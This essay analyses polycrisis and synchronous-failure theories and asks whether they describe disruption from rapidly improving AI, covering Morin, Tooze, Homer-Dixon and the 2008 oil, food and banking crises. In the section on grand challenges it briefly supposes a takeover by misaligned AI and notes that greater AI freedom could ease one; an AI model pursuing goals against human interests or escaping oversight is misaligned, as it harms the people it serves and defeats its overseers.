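# Polycrisis and synchronous failure as accounts of AI-driven disruption

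## What are polycrisis and synchronous failure, and why apply them to AI?

A polycrisis is a set of causally linked crises in several systems, such as finance, food, energy or public health. The links make their combined harm different from, and usually greater than, the harm they would do separately. Synchronous failure is a more specific account of how a polycrisis could happen, in which slow pressures build up in separate systems until several break down at nearly the same time and the damage spreads. Researchers developed both ideas to explain trouble in banking, oil, grain, climate and disease. Some writers on AI now expect it to bring many large challenges within a few years. If they are right, these ideas might describe what would happen.

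### The basic terms

*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) defines a system as a set of causally connected parts that persists as a recognisable whole. A forest in a dry region is one example, with its trees, soil, water and animals and the people who live in it and manage it. The global food system and the financial system are others.

A stress is a slow process that weakens a system's ability to absorb shocks, such as a drought that deepens year after year in a forest. A trigger is a fast event, such as a lightning strike, that sets off a crisis in the weakened system. Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024), in *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, a guide from the Canadian research centre the Cascade Institute, give rough timescales of years or decades for a stress and seconds to weeks for a trigger. The fire needs both the drought and a spark, since lightning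 does little to a wet forest. People can measure the drought but can't forecast the strike. Lawrence and colleagues complain that in 2023, during Canada's worst wildfire season on record, several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires and refused to consider the stresses that had made the fires so destructive.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues define a crisis as a sudden event that significantly harms a large number of people within a short time. A fire in an empty wilderness does not qualify, and neither does a near miss. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is therefore not a crisis by their definition, because war did not break out. They accept this odd result so that counting crises does not depend on judging how frightened people were. The event also does not have to be a surprise, so a disaster that experts predicted for years still counts. Both choices matter for AI because much of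 the writing on it concerns harms that people foresee but that have not happened.

Coping capacity is a society's ability to absorb stress, or adapt to it, without losing essential functions. For the forest, it includes fire crews, cleared firebreaks and evacuation plans. Homer-Dixon and colleagues chose the phrase over the more familiar "resilience" to emphasize what people decide to do. When stress exceeds coping capacity, the system is in overload. This can happen because the drought worsens, or because the government lays off half the firefighters while the drought stays the same.

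In a feedback loop, an effect acts back on its cause. For example, a fire dries the trees around it, dry trees catch fire more easily, and the larger fire dries more trees. This is a positive feedback loop, where "positive" means self-strengthening, not desirable. The fire also uses up its fuel, which eventually puts it out, and this is a negative feedback loop.

So far only one system is in crisis. Suppose the fire also brings down power lines, and the power cut disables a city hospital already full of people with smoke injuries and stops the pumps that fire crews rely on. Three systems are now in crisis, and the power cut makes the fire that caused it harder to fight. Lawrence and colleagues use "global polycrisis" for the planetary version, in which crises in several global systems become causally entangled and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. They distinguish it from systemic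 risk, an older term for the chance that a whole system fails and not just one of its parts. Analysts usually study that risk in one or two systems, while a polycrisis is harm already under way in several.

### Where the words came from

Edgar Morin, a French sociologist and philosopher, and Anne Brigitte Kern coined "polycrisis" in a 1993 book, published in English in 1999. They argued that the vital problem of the time was the tangle of crises rather than any single threat. In 2013 Mark Swilling, a South African sustainability scholar, adopted the word for global economic and political crises that multiply one another's effects. In the later 2010s Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, applied it to Europe's migration, financial and Brexit troubles.

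The word "polycrisis" came into wider use after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The historian Adam Tooze and researchers at the Cascade Institute used it that year to describe the combined effects of the war, climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic. It caught on among officials, executives and commentators at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023. Critics soon objected, some because they thought it described nothing new and others because they thought it drew attention away from the economic interests behind the crises. The Cascade Institute agreed that the word would be useless if it loosely covered all the world's problems, and responded with stricter definitions.

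Synchronous failure has a separate origin. Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, used the term in 2006 and developed it into a model in the 2015 paper with ten co-authors, most of them affiliated with the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a Swedish institute that studies how societies and ecosystems interact. They argued that a common causal pattern makes the world's crises coincide, rather than chance, as the then-popular phrase "perfect storm" implies. Carl Folke, one of the co-authors, says in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A new landscape of global crises* (2015) that the practical worry is that human wellbeing depends on tightly connected energy, food, water, climate and financial systems.

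Homer-Dixon links the two lines of work, as he also co-wrote the Cascade Institute's guide. The institute's account of polycrisis adopts the 2015 paper's definition of crisis and its idea of slow stress that ends in sudden breakdown. But "polycrisis" names a condition, while synchronous failure is a hypothesis about what produces it, so the world could be in a polycrisis even if the hypothesis is wrong about the causes.

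### Why AI might bring many challenges at once

The argument about AI comes from a different literature. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would start soon after AI matches human researchers, whenever that happens.

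They reason mostly by comparing growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, that better algorithms make the same computing power about three times as effective each year, and that improvements after the main training add roughly another factor of three. Together these raise the capabilities of the best models as if computing power alone were growing more than thirtyfold a year. This growth barely affects the world's total research effort while AI does only a small part of it, but once AI's share rivals the human share, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's pace.

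Using a simple model, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about 1,000 times more research effort. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They project a much larger increase, of between ten billion and a hundred trillion times, over the ten years after AI reaches parity.

That enormous margin makes the conclusion look safer than it is. The allowance for experiments rests on a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which enough extra thinking can always make up for a fixed stock of laboratories and machines. If some experiments can't be sped up, no amount of extra thinking will help. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect slower gains in fields such as drug development and particle physics, and faster ones in mathematics and computer science.

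Evidence from late 2026 supports the early steps of the argument better than the later ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that the AI capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original results, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on close access to the company, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards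 Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessment found that capabilities are advancing at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the speed-up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers this strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

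Human decision-making does not speed up to match technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to settle his reply to the Soviet ultimatum. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, though people would still have to take in the advice. In Homer-Dixon's vocabulary, their claim is that the load grows tenfold while coping capacity grows much less. METR's update gives some reason to take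 this mismatch seriously. Newsroom America reports that AI is improving fastest where a computer can check the answer and remains weaker at tasks that call for judgment; when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the decisions that would crowd into such a period "grand challenges". The best known is a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Their list goes well beyond it:

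- Highly destructive technologies, among them engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals.
- Concentration of power. Dictators today depend on supporters who can desert them, and an automated army and bureaucracy would end that dependence.
- Value lock-in, in which a regime keeps its principles in force indefinitely by copying loyal AI systems, or states bind themselves to agreements they can never leave.
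- AI agents and digital minds, which raise questions of who is liable for an agent's actions and whether some AI systems have welfare or deserve rights.
- Space governance, because the first country or company to exploit resources beyond Earth could turn a brief lead into lasting dominance.
- New competitive pressures that reward whoever takes the most risks with safety, and that push people to hand more and more of society's functions to AI.
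- Epistemic disruption, meaning damage to how people reason and form beliefs. AI could spread persuasive falsehoods, or make people so wary of persuasion that they ignore good advice.
- Abundance, where the challenge is to capture very large gains and share them.
- Developments that nobody has thought of yet.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if decisions about it shift the expected value of civilisation's future by at least a tenth of one percent, on a scale from immediate extinction to the best achievable outcome. A grand challenge need not be a crisis or cause sudden harm. An engineered pandemic or a drone war would easily meet Homer-Dixon's three conditions, but an unfair division of the solar system might never hurt anyone suddenly, and a dictatorship secured by loyal machines could be dreadful yet perfectly stable. Theories of crisis can therefore cover only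 part of what MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

### Arriving together and making one another worse

Their main argument concerns timing: one driver, many challenges, a few years. It does not follow that the challenges will form a polycrisis.

If the same drought dries out two valleys in the dry region and one thunderstorm ignites both, the shared stress and the shared trigger explain why the fires happen together. If each fire burns as it would have alone, the total damage is just the sum of the two. Amplification requires one fire to make the other worse, for instance by throwing embers over the ridge. This can also happen indirectly, if the region has only one fire crew and the second valley burns longer because the crew is busy in the first. The indirect route matters for AI, where the scarce resource is the time and attention of human decision-makers.

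A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether crises only coincide or also amplify each other. Suppose two crises each have a 10% chance of striking in a given decade, and each does 100 units of harm. If they are independent, both strike in 1% of decades. If a common driver ties them together completely, both strike in 10% of decades and neither strikes in the rest. They are then ten times as likely to coincide, but average harm per decade is 20 units either way. Now suppose they amplify each other, so that together they do 300 units of harm instead of 200. Average harm rises to 21 units if they are independent and to 30 if they always coincide. A common driver alone makes the worst decades more common without changing average harm, but it greatly increases the harm that any amplification adds on average.

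MacAskill and Moorhouse mention some links between their challenges. Giving AI systems more freedom, out of concern for their welfare, could make a takeover easier. They also describe how AI could improve society's collective reasoning, making leaders less likely to mishandle the other challenges. Lawrence and colleagues also allow that one crisis may sometimes dampen another. Claims of amplification therefore need separate evidence for each pair of harms. That evidence should include a causal path from one harm to the other and grounds for thinking that the second would have been milder without the first.

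Whether crises coincide or feed each other also affects what governments should do. Separate agencies can handle crises that only coincide, provided each has enough staff and money. Lawrence and colleagues warn that when crises feed each other, policymakers may be unable to resolve either one without first dealing with the other.

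## Did Morin and Tooze leave room for a single cause?

The original texts on polycrisis leave more room for a single cause than some of their statements suggest. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern, who coined the word, denied that any one problem outranks the rest. Adam Tooze, who did most to spread it, wrote that a single cause is no longer plausible. If a polycrisis must have many causes by definition, crises that all stem from fast-improving AI cannot be one, however badly they interact.

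### Morin and Kern's candidate for the number-one problem

Morin and Kern (1993) make the argument in about a page of their book *Terre-Patrie*, published in English as *Homeland Earth*. In *La agonia planetaria*, the Spanish version of the chapter, they first discuss the world's troubles in turn, including an unstable world economy, population growth, ecological damage, failed development in poor countries, resurgent nationalism and a general loss of faith in the future. They then say it would be desirable to rank the problems so that people could concentrate on the biggest.

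They have a candidate for a single cause, "technoscience", by which they mean science and technology driving each other forward with nobody in control. They concede that technoscience governs the problems of development and of modern civilisation, and that it brought about the population boom and the ecological threat. Elsewhere in the chapter they call it the axis and motor of the planet's agony.

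But they do not rank it first. Bringing it under control today would not by itself end the tragedy of development, solve the population problem or lift the ecological threat. It and the whole of civilisation also depend on each other, so tracing the causes back leads in a circle. And nobody could tackle it in isolation, or in the same way in every region. They conclude that there are several vital problems, and that the number-one problem is their "complex intersolidarity", the way that problems, conflicts, crises and runaway processes depend on one another.

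The point about control concerns cures, so it is compatible with a shared origin. A dropped cigarette can start a forest fire, even though taking the cigarette away won't put the fire out. Morin and Kern come close to affirming a shared origin when they write that at least one of the causes of everything that threatens humanity as a whole has to do with the growth of science and technology.

The same chapter describes three crises with one origin, the collapse of communism, though Morin and Kern don't present them that way. The region from Gdansk to Vladivostok had a political crisis because the new democracies were fragile, an economic crisis because people had lost the old system's guarantees without yet gaining the benefits of a new one, and a national crisis as newly sovereign peoples turned on their own minorities. Morin and Kern describe these crises as worsening one another, with economic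 misery encouraging nationalist hysteria and both opening the way to new dictatorships.

### Why Morin thought in circles

Morin spent nearly thirty years on *La Méthode*, a six-volume work on how to think about complex things. Patel's (2026) obituary of him, *Where the danger lies*, summarizes its argument that reality is interconnected, but schools, sciences and governments divide it into separate parts. In their polycrisis chapter, Morin and Kern direct this criticism mainly at economists. They complain that economics became mathematically precise by leaving out politics and culture, so economists forgot that the economy depends on things that also depend on it.

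Their example of the damage is a hydroelectric project at James Bay in Quebec. The planners wanted cheap electricity and aluminium plants. The new reservoirs cut the migration routes of the caribou and made the fish inedible. Cree men who had lived by hunting and fishing went to work on the dams, then lost those jobs too, and alcoholism spread among the young. One project caused all these harms, but each harm also made the next one worse.

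If problems cause one another in a loop, it may still make sense to ask which came first, but not which ranks above the rest. Morin and Kern's idea of a crisis also counts against a single dominant cause. Homer-Dixon and colleagues define a crisis by the harm it does, while Morin and Kern identify it by growing uncertainty, the failure of the negative feedbacks that hold a system steady, the spread of positive feedbacks, and rising opportunity as well as danger. By Morin and Kern's definition, runaway technology is already part of the crisis, so it makes little sense to treat it as an outside cause.

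This outlook is weak because it's hard to see what could count against it. Morin and Kern write, for instance, that the loss of faith in the future strengthens nationalism, which disrupts the economy, which breaks up states. Each step is plausible, but Morin and Kern don't test any of them. They also bring back a kind of root cause. After denying that any problem comes first, they blame fragmented thinking for much of what has gone wrong, and they finish with a "problem of problems", humanity's inability to become humanity.

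In *The Polycrisis Demands a Renewed Humanism* (Morin, 2025), Morin described the polycrisis as a cascade of intertwined causes, in which climate change forces people to migrate, migration feeds xenophobia, and xenophobia weakens the cooperation that might have slowed climate change. He also described science, technology, the economy and industry as together pushing this cascade along, and called them a "four-engine" machine driving the world. UNAM's *Tejido final. La arborescencia de las causalidades* uses the same phrase in its search for underlying causes.

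Few people who now use the word "polycrisis" got it from Morin. Mesnil-Duprat (2026), in *From Crisology to Polycrisis*, reviewed 257 academic texts and found that the share citing Morin fell from 100% in 1993–2006 to 6% in 2022–2024. The English translators may have contributed, since they turned his noun into an adjective, "polycrisical". Most people now use the word in a sense that owes more to Tooze.

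### What Tooze ruled out

In *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (2022), a Financial Times essay, Tooze writes that "it no longer seems plausible to point to a single cause" for the crises since the late 2000s, and that this is why they are so bewildering. By implication, he adds, there is no single fix either. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when a communist could blame late capitalism, an ecologist too much growth, and an anxious conservative an excess of entitlement. Each could also imagine a sweeping solution, such as social revolution or free markets. Tooze no longer expects one climactic crisis that might bring a resolution, an ending he calls Wagnerian.

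Taken literally, this is a claim about what people can believe. The communist, the ecologist and the conservative each had a different single cause, and they can't all have been right. People in the 1970s had confident theories, but that doesn't mean the world was simpler. A writer at Quartz objected that a single cause was never plausible. That seems correct, but it only partly weakens Tooze's argument, much of which is about the loss of confidence. In a companion post on his newsletter, *Polycrisis*, Tooze says that needing such an unspecific term shows how poorly we understand our situation.

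In the same post he considers the objection that economic development drives all these crises, so there is really just one big crisis. His first answer, that the crises are too diverse, is weak because one cause can have very different effects. An earthquake can burn a city, flood it and bankrupt its insurers. His second and better answer is that "development" explains little until someone can say what it is and how it works, and he doubts that anyone can. Here he draws on Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science who argued that modern societies misunderstand themselves.

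Tooze expects Marxist friends to say that it all comes down to capitalism. He replies that serious Marxists had dropped single-cause theories of crisis by the 1960s, and that they would now have to explain how a China run by its Communist Party became the biggest force behind humanity's impact on the planet. A critic in The Brooklyn Rail (2023) attributed this reply to Tooze's identification with the technocratic elite. The critic may be right about that, but the criticism doesn't answer Tooze's question about China.

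Tooze's definition of a polycrisis doesn't mention the number of causes. Earlier in 2022, in *Defining polycrisis*, he had listed seven large risks for the next 6 to 18 months, including a new Covid variant, nuclear escalation in Ukraine and a global hunger crisis. He drew up a table in which each row shows how one risk would affect each of the others. A recession, for example, makes a debt crisis in the eurozone more likely, which would further depress Europe's economy. Every other major risk makes hunger worse, but hunger is unlikely to worsen them because it mostly strikes people with no power. Tooze calls many of the entries debatable, but he offers the table as a picture of a polycrisis, a situation in which the whole is more dangerous than the sum of its parts.

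The table has no column for where the risks came from, so no entry would have to change even if all seven turned out to have one hidden cause. Tooze's remark about single causes is therefore best read as a diagnosis of the world in 2022, which could have been wrong then or could become wrong later. The newsletter Imperfect Notes similarly describes him as resisting the temptation to name a primary crisis so that he can look at how the crises interact.

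Tooze's later writing gives some support to a stricter reading. In 2025, in *Polycrisis & the critique of capitalocentrism*, he defended the concept as a deliberately "weak theory", useful because it irritates people who think they already have the explanation. By that September, in *Polycrisis revisited*, he had decided that the word no longer suited the general situation. He argued that identifiable people were now driving events, and that Netanyahu "is not a pandemic". Talk of crisis can confuse matters when it doesn't specify the drivers and their relative weight. A handful of companies and governments decide how fast AI advances, so he might well object to calling its consequences a polycrisis. That objection would be about naming who is responsible, and would leave open whether the consequences interact.

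### The case for a root cause

Tooze's Marxist critics think he gave up on explanation too early. Farwa Sial argued in 2023 that talk of polycrisis hides the capitalist interests at the root of the world's troubles. In *The mirage of polycrisis*, Cant (2025) argues that the concept replaces structural explanation. Bieler (2026) cites the table of seven risks as proof, arguing that Tooze's counting of challenges and mapping of their possible effects on one another is a purely empirical exercise.

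Palley (2026), in *Capitalism and the polycrisis*, makes the case most fully. He asks whether the world has a few bad apples or a bad barrel, and counts six crises: economic instability, inequality, AI and robotics, a drift towards fascism, American militarism and ecological catastrophe. On the "bad apples" view, which he attributes to liberals, each crisis has its own origin and nothing unites them, though they may aggravate one another. Anyone who finds the list too gloomy can drop one or two. On the "bad barrel" view, capitalism produces all six. His diagrams of the two views contain the same crises, but the second adds capitalism as their common cause.

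Palley classifies Tooze under "bad apples". This is fair in that Tooze names no common cause, but unfair if it suggests that he thinks the crises coincide by bad luck. In a passage from 2023 that he repeats in *Polycrisis revisited*, Tooze insists that the coincidence of shocks is "not accidental" and that the shocks amplify themselves.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer and speaker who helped found the Consilience Project, looks for a cause deeper than capitalism. He has popularised the term "metacrisis", mostly in talks and interviews. In his account, environmental collapse, arms races and dangerous technology come from a small number of "generator functions", patterns of behaviour that keep producing new risks. The main one is rivalry. When competitors must use every advantage or lose to someone who will, each has reason to do things that harm everyone, and more powerful technology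 increases the damage. Solving the risks one at a time therefore can't work, because the same rivalry will produce others. This sounds right for an arms race. It is less convincing for a pandemic that starts when a virus jumps from an animal to a person, though rivalry may well hamper the response.

*The social pathology of polycrisis* is a more cautious attempt to find out whether the polycrisis has a root cause. It starts from the premise that nobody wanted the polycrisis, so it must be an unintended consequence of human behaviour, the result of something gone wrong. But thousands of unrelated decisions, each with a small bad side effect, could also add up to a polycrisis nobody intended, without any single thing having gone wrong.

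### What a root cause leaves unexplained

Even if Palley is right about capitalism, it can't alone explain why some years are worse than others, because it was present in 2008 and 2022 but also in much quieter years. A critic has to add what changed, as Palley does when he says that the neoliberal era since 1980 brought the polycrisis to the surface. The critic also has to say which crisis acts on which, by what route and how strongly, which means filling in a table much like Tooze's. Palley gives the example that AI may widen inequality, which may then hasten the drift to fascism. He uses it to describe the view he opposes, but it fits his own account equally well.

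A common cause may produce two crises without the first making the second worse. We can test whether it does by preventing the first crisis while leaving the cause in place. If the second crisis is then milder, the first was amplifying it. With the two burning valleys, this means putting out the first fire while the drought continues.

The critics are right, however, that knowing how A worsens B doesn't explain why A and B keep coming back. Cutting the link between them helps a government, but it will still face both again if their common cause, C, persists. Tooze partly admits this in the Financial Times essay, where he says that crisis-fighting and technological fixes rarely deal with the underlying trends, so the better we cope, the more the tension builds.

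### Covid-19 as a test

Whether crises with a common cause can count as a polycrisis depends on how strictly the term is read. A strict reading requires the crises to have separate causes. A looser one, such as the Cascade Institute's definition, requires only that they interact. Challenges that all stem from AI might therefore count as a polycrisis, but only on the looser reading.

Covid-19 is a good test because one virus set off several crises. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2023), Tooze said that the shutdown cut world output by 15–20% within weeks and that the pandemic left a profound mental health crisis. Mackenzie and Sahay (2022) also describe a financial crisis in *An Introduction*, the first issue of a newsletter called The Polycrisis. Dozens of low-income and smaller middle-income countries were sliding towards default because their foreign income had suddenly dropped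 and their healthcare costs were climbing.

On the strict reading, none of this was a polycrisis until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and added a second cause. That reading excludes a standard example, because Tooze had already used the word for the Covid shock in a book published in September 2021. A defender could reply that the virus was never the only cause, since the debt crises also required creditors to fail to head them off, and Mackenzie and Sahay do blame the creditors. But if background conditions like that count as separate causes, every crisis has several, including any that AI set off, and the strict reading excludes nothing.

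The looser reading requires more work, because someone has to show that the crises interacted. The debt crises are a mixed case. Healthcare costs do link one crisis to the other, since a country with fewer sick people would have had smaller bills and less debt. But the lost foreign income came from the common cause, because an island that kept the virus out completely would still have lost its tourists.

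The clearer examples of amplification come after the invasion. Britain's government fell in 2022 after a panic in the market for its bonds. Tooze traces investors' nerves partly to the huge cost of subsidising energy and partly to the Bank of England's plan to sell the bonds it had bought during the pandemic. Meanwhile, as Mackenzie and Sahay describe, Europe and the richer countries of East Asia were bidding against each other for gas. Pakistan had weeks of rolling power cuts, and a grid collapse in Bangladesh left over a hundred million people facing blackouts. Governments that had come out of the pandemic short of dollars were badly placed to compete for gas. These cases would satisfy the strict reading too, because the virus did not cause the war. Covid shows that crises with one origin can make one another worse, but the best-documented damage came after a second, independent shock.

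The looser reading is still the better one for AI, because whether a set of crises has a single cause depends on how far back a writer traces it. MacAskill and Moorhouse start with AI and follow its consequences, while Palley starts with capitalism and treats AI as one of its six results. Both accounts describe the same harm, and in both, one crisis adds to another in the same way.

A common driver does make a practical difference because it gives leaders one place to intervene, which Tooze thought they lacked in 2022. Morin and Kern's warning that controlling technology would not undo its effects applies to harm already under way, and most of the grand challenges that MacAskill and Moorhouse list have not yet arrived. Slowing or steering AI now could prevent several of them at once, but it would do much less for crises that had already begun to sustain one another.

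## How does synchronous failure work, and does 2008 bear it out?

Neither Morin nor Tooze explains why crises in different systems break out within months of one another. Homer-Dixon and colleagues try to, and their evidence is the oil, grain and banking crises of 2008. Their model describes that year's food crisis fairly well. It describes the financial crisis less well, because oil probably helped tip the United States into recession but seems to have been only a small cause of the banking crisis.

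### Three trends

The model begins with three trends that have run for decades. The first is growing scale. The world economy has grown nearly twentyfold since the 1950s, and the flow of resources out of nature and waste back into it about sevenfold. The second is growing connectivity, as the links that move goods, energy and information have become denser and faster and can carry more. The third is growing homogeneity, as people in different countries increasingly use the same technologies, farming methods, institutions and business practices.

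Connectivity and homogeneity reinforce each other. Firms that sell worldwide tend to adopt one cheap, standard way of doing things and to cut spare capacity. Standard parts and rules, in turn, make it easier to connect more countries.

Growth in scale strains several things at once, such as oilfields, fisheries and the climate. Connectivity lets a failure in one place reach others quickly, and homogeneity means the others probably share the same weakness. A disease that attacks one variety of wheat does far more damage where all farmers grow that variety than where they grow ten. Connectivity can also lower coping capacity, since the people who run a power grid or a bank have more to watch and find it harder to see how the parts affect one another. If a crisis reaches everywhere, nobody outside it is left to help with repairs. Homer-Dixon and colleagues contrast this with the collapse of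 the Soviet bloc around 1990, which stayed within one region and one set of institutions. They accept that connections also help, because a place in trouble can draw supplies from its neighbours.

Trends this steady can't explain why a crisis starts in one year and not the next, and blaming capitalism had the same problem. The model needs a threshold to explain the timing.

### From slow stress to sudden crisis

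Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the first of their three processes the "long fuse big bang". A stress builds for years with little visible effect, and then the system changes abruptly. The change comes at overload, when the stress exceeds the system's capacity to cope. The idea comes partly from political science. Samuel Huntington, for example, argued in 1968 that a society becomes unstable when political participation outgrows its political institutions.

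"Synchronous Failure" borrows two models of the big bang from the study of complex systems. In one, the system flips into a different state, as when a clear lake turns murky. In the other, it suddenly releases energy that has built up inside it, as in an avalanche. A lake may stay murky even after the pollution that clouded it has declined, whereas a mountainside starts collecting snow again after an avalanche.

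The second process, "simultaneous stresses", occurs when two or more stresses act on the same system. In the third, the "ramifying cascade", a sudden failure at one point in a tightly connected network spreads to neighbouring points and then beyond them.

These processes fit into two stages. In stage one, slow stresses combine inside systems that are still largely separate, and each system drifts towards overload. Triggers then turn overload into crisis. In stage two, the crises act on one another and spread through the network within weeks or months. The systems break down at nearly the same time because links formed long before have brought them close to overload together. If two systems are both close to overload, a trigger needs to push only one into crisis, and the disturbance can push the other into crisis too. *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2023) later gave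 a fuller account of how such crises become entangled.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect this kind of crisis to become more common. They say it will have more of its origins in the natural world than past crises did, involve more systems, cover more of the globe and develop faster. They anticipate the objection that this is too gloomy because crises have often pushed people to invent and reform. They reply that humanity's problems are getting worse while its ability to solve them is improving, and that in 2015 nobody could be sure which would outpace the other.

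### When two tolerable stresses become intolerable

Suppose a region's food supply has a coping capacity of 1. A drought adds a stress of 0.6, and a jump in the price of fertiliser adds 0.5. The region can cope with either one alone. If both come in the same year, the total stress is 1.1 and the food supply is overloaded, even though neither affected the other.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues move too quickly when they discuss how stresses combine. They distinguish multiplicative stresses, whose combined effect is more than their sum, from additive ones. They say multiplicative stresses have an "and" relationship, in which each is necessary, just as an outbreak of a mosquito-borne disease needs both the germ and the mosquito. Additive stresses have an "or" relationship, in which any one could be enough.

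The drought and the fertiliser price are additive, yet neither is enough to cause overload alone. Whether one stress suffices depends on its size, so a drought of 1.2 would have been enough. The paper partly allows for this by saying that overload happens when one stress "and/or" the other is strong enough. But an analyst who took the "or" literally could show that neither the drought nor the fertiliser price could have caused a famine alone, and wrongly conclude that the two must have magnified each other, when they only had to add up. Taking the "and" literally could also mislead her, because drought might make a fertiliser shortage do more damage even if a severe enough drought could ruin the harvest without any shortage.

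The threshold also complicates the definition of a polycrisis, which depends on whether joint harm differs from the sum of separate harms. Suppose the region suffers no harm below a ratio of one and 100 units above it. The drought and the fertiliser price each do no harm alone, but together they do 100 units, which exceeds the sum only because of the threshold. Joint harm can also be less than the sum. If the stresses were 1.2 and 1.3, each would do 100 units of harm alone, but together they would still do only 100, because the food supply would collapse only once.

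A common driver leaves average harm unchanged when each crisis does a fixed amount of harm, but it can raise average harm when there is a threshold. If the drought and the fertiliser price each strike in one decade out of ten, average harm is 1 unit per decade when they are independent and 10 units when a common driver makes them always coincide. Neither stress acts on the other, but they use up the same coping capacity. Challenges from AI could also use up shared coping capacity, though AI might raise that capacity too.

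Applying the ratio to real events is harder. Homer-Dixon and colleagues say this requires valid and independent measures of both stress and coping capacity, and they give no figures for either in 2008. Without such measures, the argument can easily become circular, because the only proof that the system was overloaded is that it collapsed.

### Oil, banks and grain in 2008

The price of oil rose from $90 a barrel in January 2008 to nearly $150 by the middle of the year, then fell below $50 by the end of it. Homer-Dixon and colleagues trace the rise to three slow stresses. Demand for liquid fuels was growing by one or two percent a year, largely because of China and India. More and more of the world's conventional oil came from fields past their peak, and each new barrel took more energy to find and pump. These stresses left the market with little slack, so small disturbances caused large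 price swings.

Stresses were also building in finance. Decades of easy credit and light regulation had encouraged banks to bundle loans, including risky American mortgages, into securities and sell them on. The eventual owners knew little about the underlying houses and borrowers, and rating agencies gave top ratings to some very poor assets. The largest banks had also come to hold similar assets and owe one another a great deal of money.

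The two systems had been affecting each other for years. Credit-fuelled growth raised demand for oil, and cheap oil in the 1980s and 1990s had made global supply chains economic. Homer-Dixon and colleagues propose that this interaction made both systems so fragile by mid-2008.

"Synchronous Failure" acknowledges that researchers disagree about what triggered the 2008 crisis, but suggests it was the rising price of petrol. In California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, developers had built huge housing tracts far from city centres, and many residents had shaky finances and long drives to work. In early June 2008 petrol passed $4 a gallon. More families could no longer afford to live there, defaults soared, and securities backed by their mortgages lost value. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, banks stopped dealing with one another because they couldn't tell who was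 solvent. World trade collapsed, every major region went into recession, and the fall in demand cut the price of oil by nearly $100 a barrel in three months.

Food prices, meanwhile, nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Four slow stresses lay behind this: good new farmland was running short, extra fertiliser and machinery were yielding less, extreme weather was becoming more frequent, and demand kept rising as populations grew and ate more meat. High oil prices raised the cost of running tractors and making fertiliser, and encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel. Low grain stocks carried over from 2007 worsened the effect of a long Australian drought. Then countries including Brazil, India and Vietnam banned food exports to protect their own people, which pushed prices up further for everyone else. Riots and violence broke out in dozens of poor countries.

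The export bans are a clear example of positive feedback, since high prices led to bans, which pushed prices higher. The low grain stocks are useful evidence because analysts could have used them as a rough measure of coping capacity before the crisis, so this part of the account avoids the circularity. Oil's role is also plausible, though some of the effect attributed to it would have happened anyway, because American law had required fuel companies to blend in biofuel since 2005, whatever oil cost.

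The link from farming back to energy looks weak, or even helpful. Homer-Dixon and colleagues stress that energy and farming each supply the other, but turning maize into fuel adds to the fuel supply. In 2008 that would have worsened the grain shortage while slightly easing the oil shortage.

How bad the food crisis was also depended on where people lived and how long they could wait. In a comment published with a paper by Hamilton (2009), the economist Alan Blinder noted that American consumer food prices rose by only 5% in 2007 and 6% in 2008. Poor families that spend much of their income on grain had no such protection. According to Homer-Dixon and colleagues, the main wheat and maize exporters produced 25% to 30% more the following year because high prices encouraged farmers to plant. The food system therefore had a good deal of coping capacity over twelve months but very little over three,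 a difference that a single ratio hides unless it specifies the period it covers.

### Did petrol prices break the suburbs?

The trigger is the weakest part of the financial story. Stock and Watson (2010), in *Disentangling the Channels of the 2008-09 Recession*, quote an index of house prices in 20 American cities that fell from 202 in April 2006 to 185 in December 2007 and 163 in August 2008. Prices had been falling for about two years when petrol reached $4 in June 2008. Expensive petrol may have sped up the fall, but it can't have started it.

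Homer-Dixon and colleagues support the suburban story with a passage from Hamilton, an American economist known for his work on oil shocks. Hamilton relies on Joe Cortright's study of Chicago, Los Angeles, Pittsburgh, Portland and Tampa. In 2007, house prices in these cities tended to rise slightly near the centre and fall in areas with long commutes, and foreclosures became more common further out. Only two of the cities are in the four states that Homer-Dixon and colleagues name. The outer areas may also have differed in ways unrelated to petrol, such as the shaky household finances that Homer-Dixon and colleagues mention themselves.

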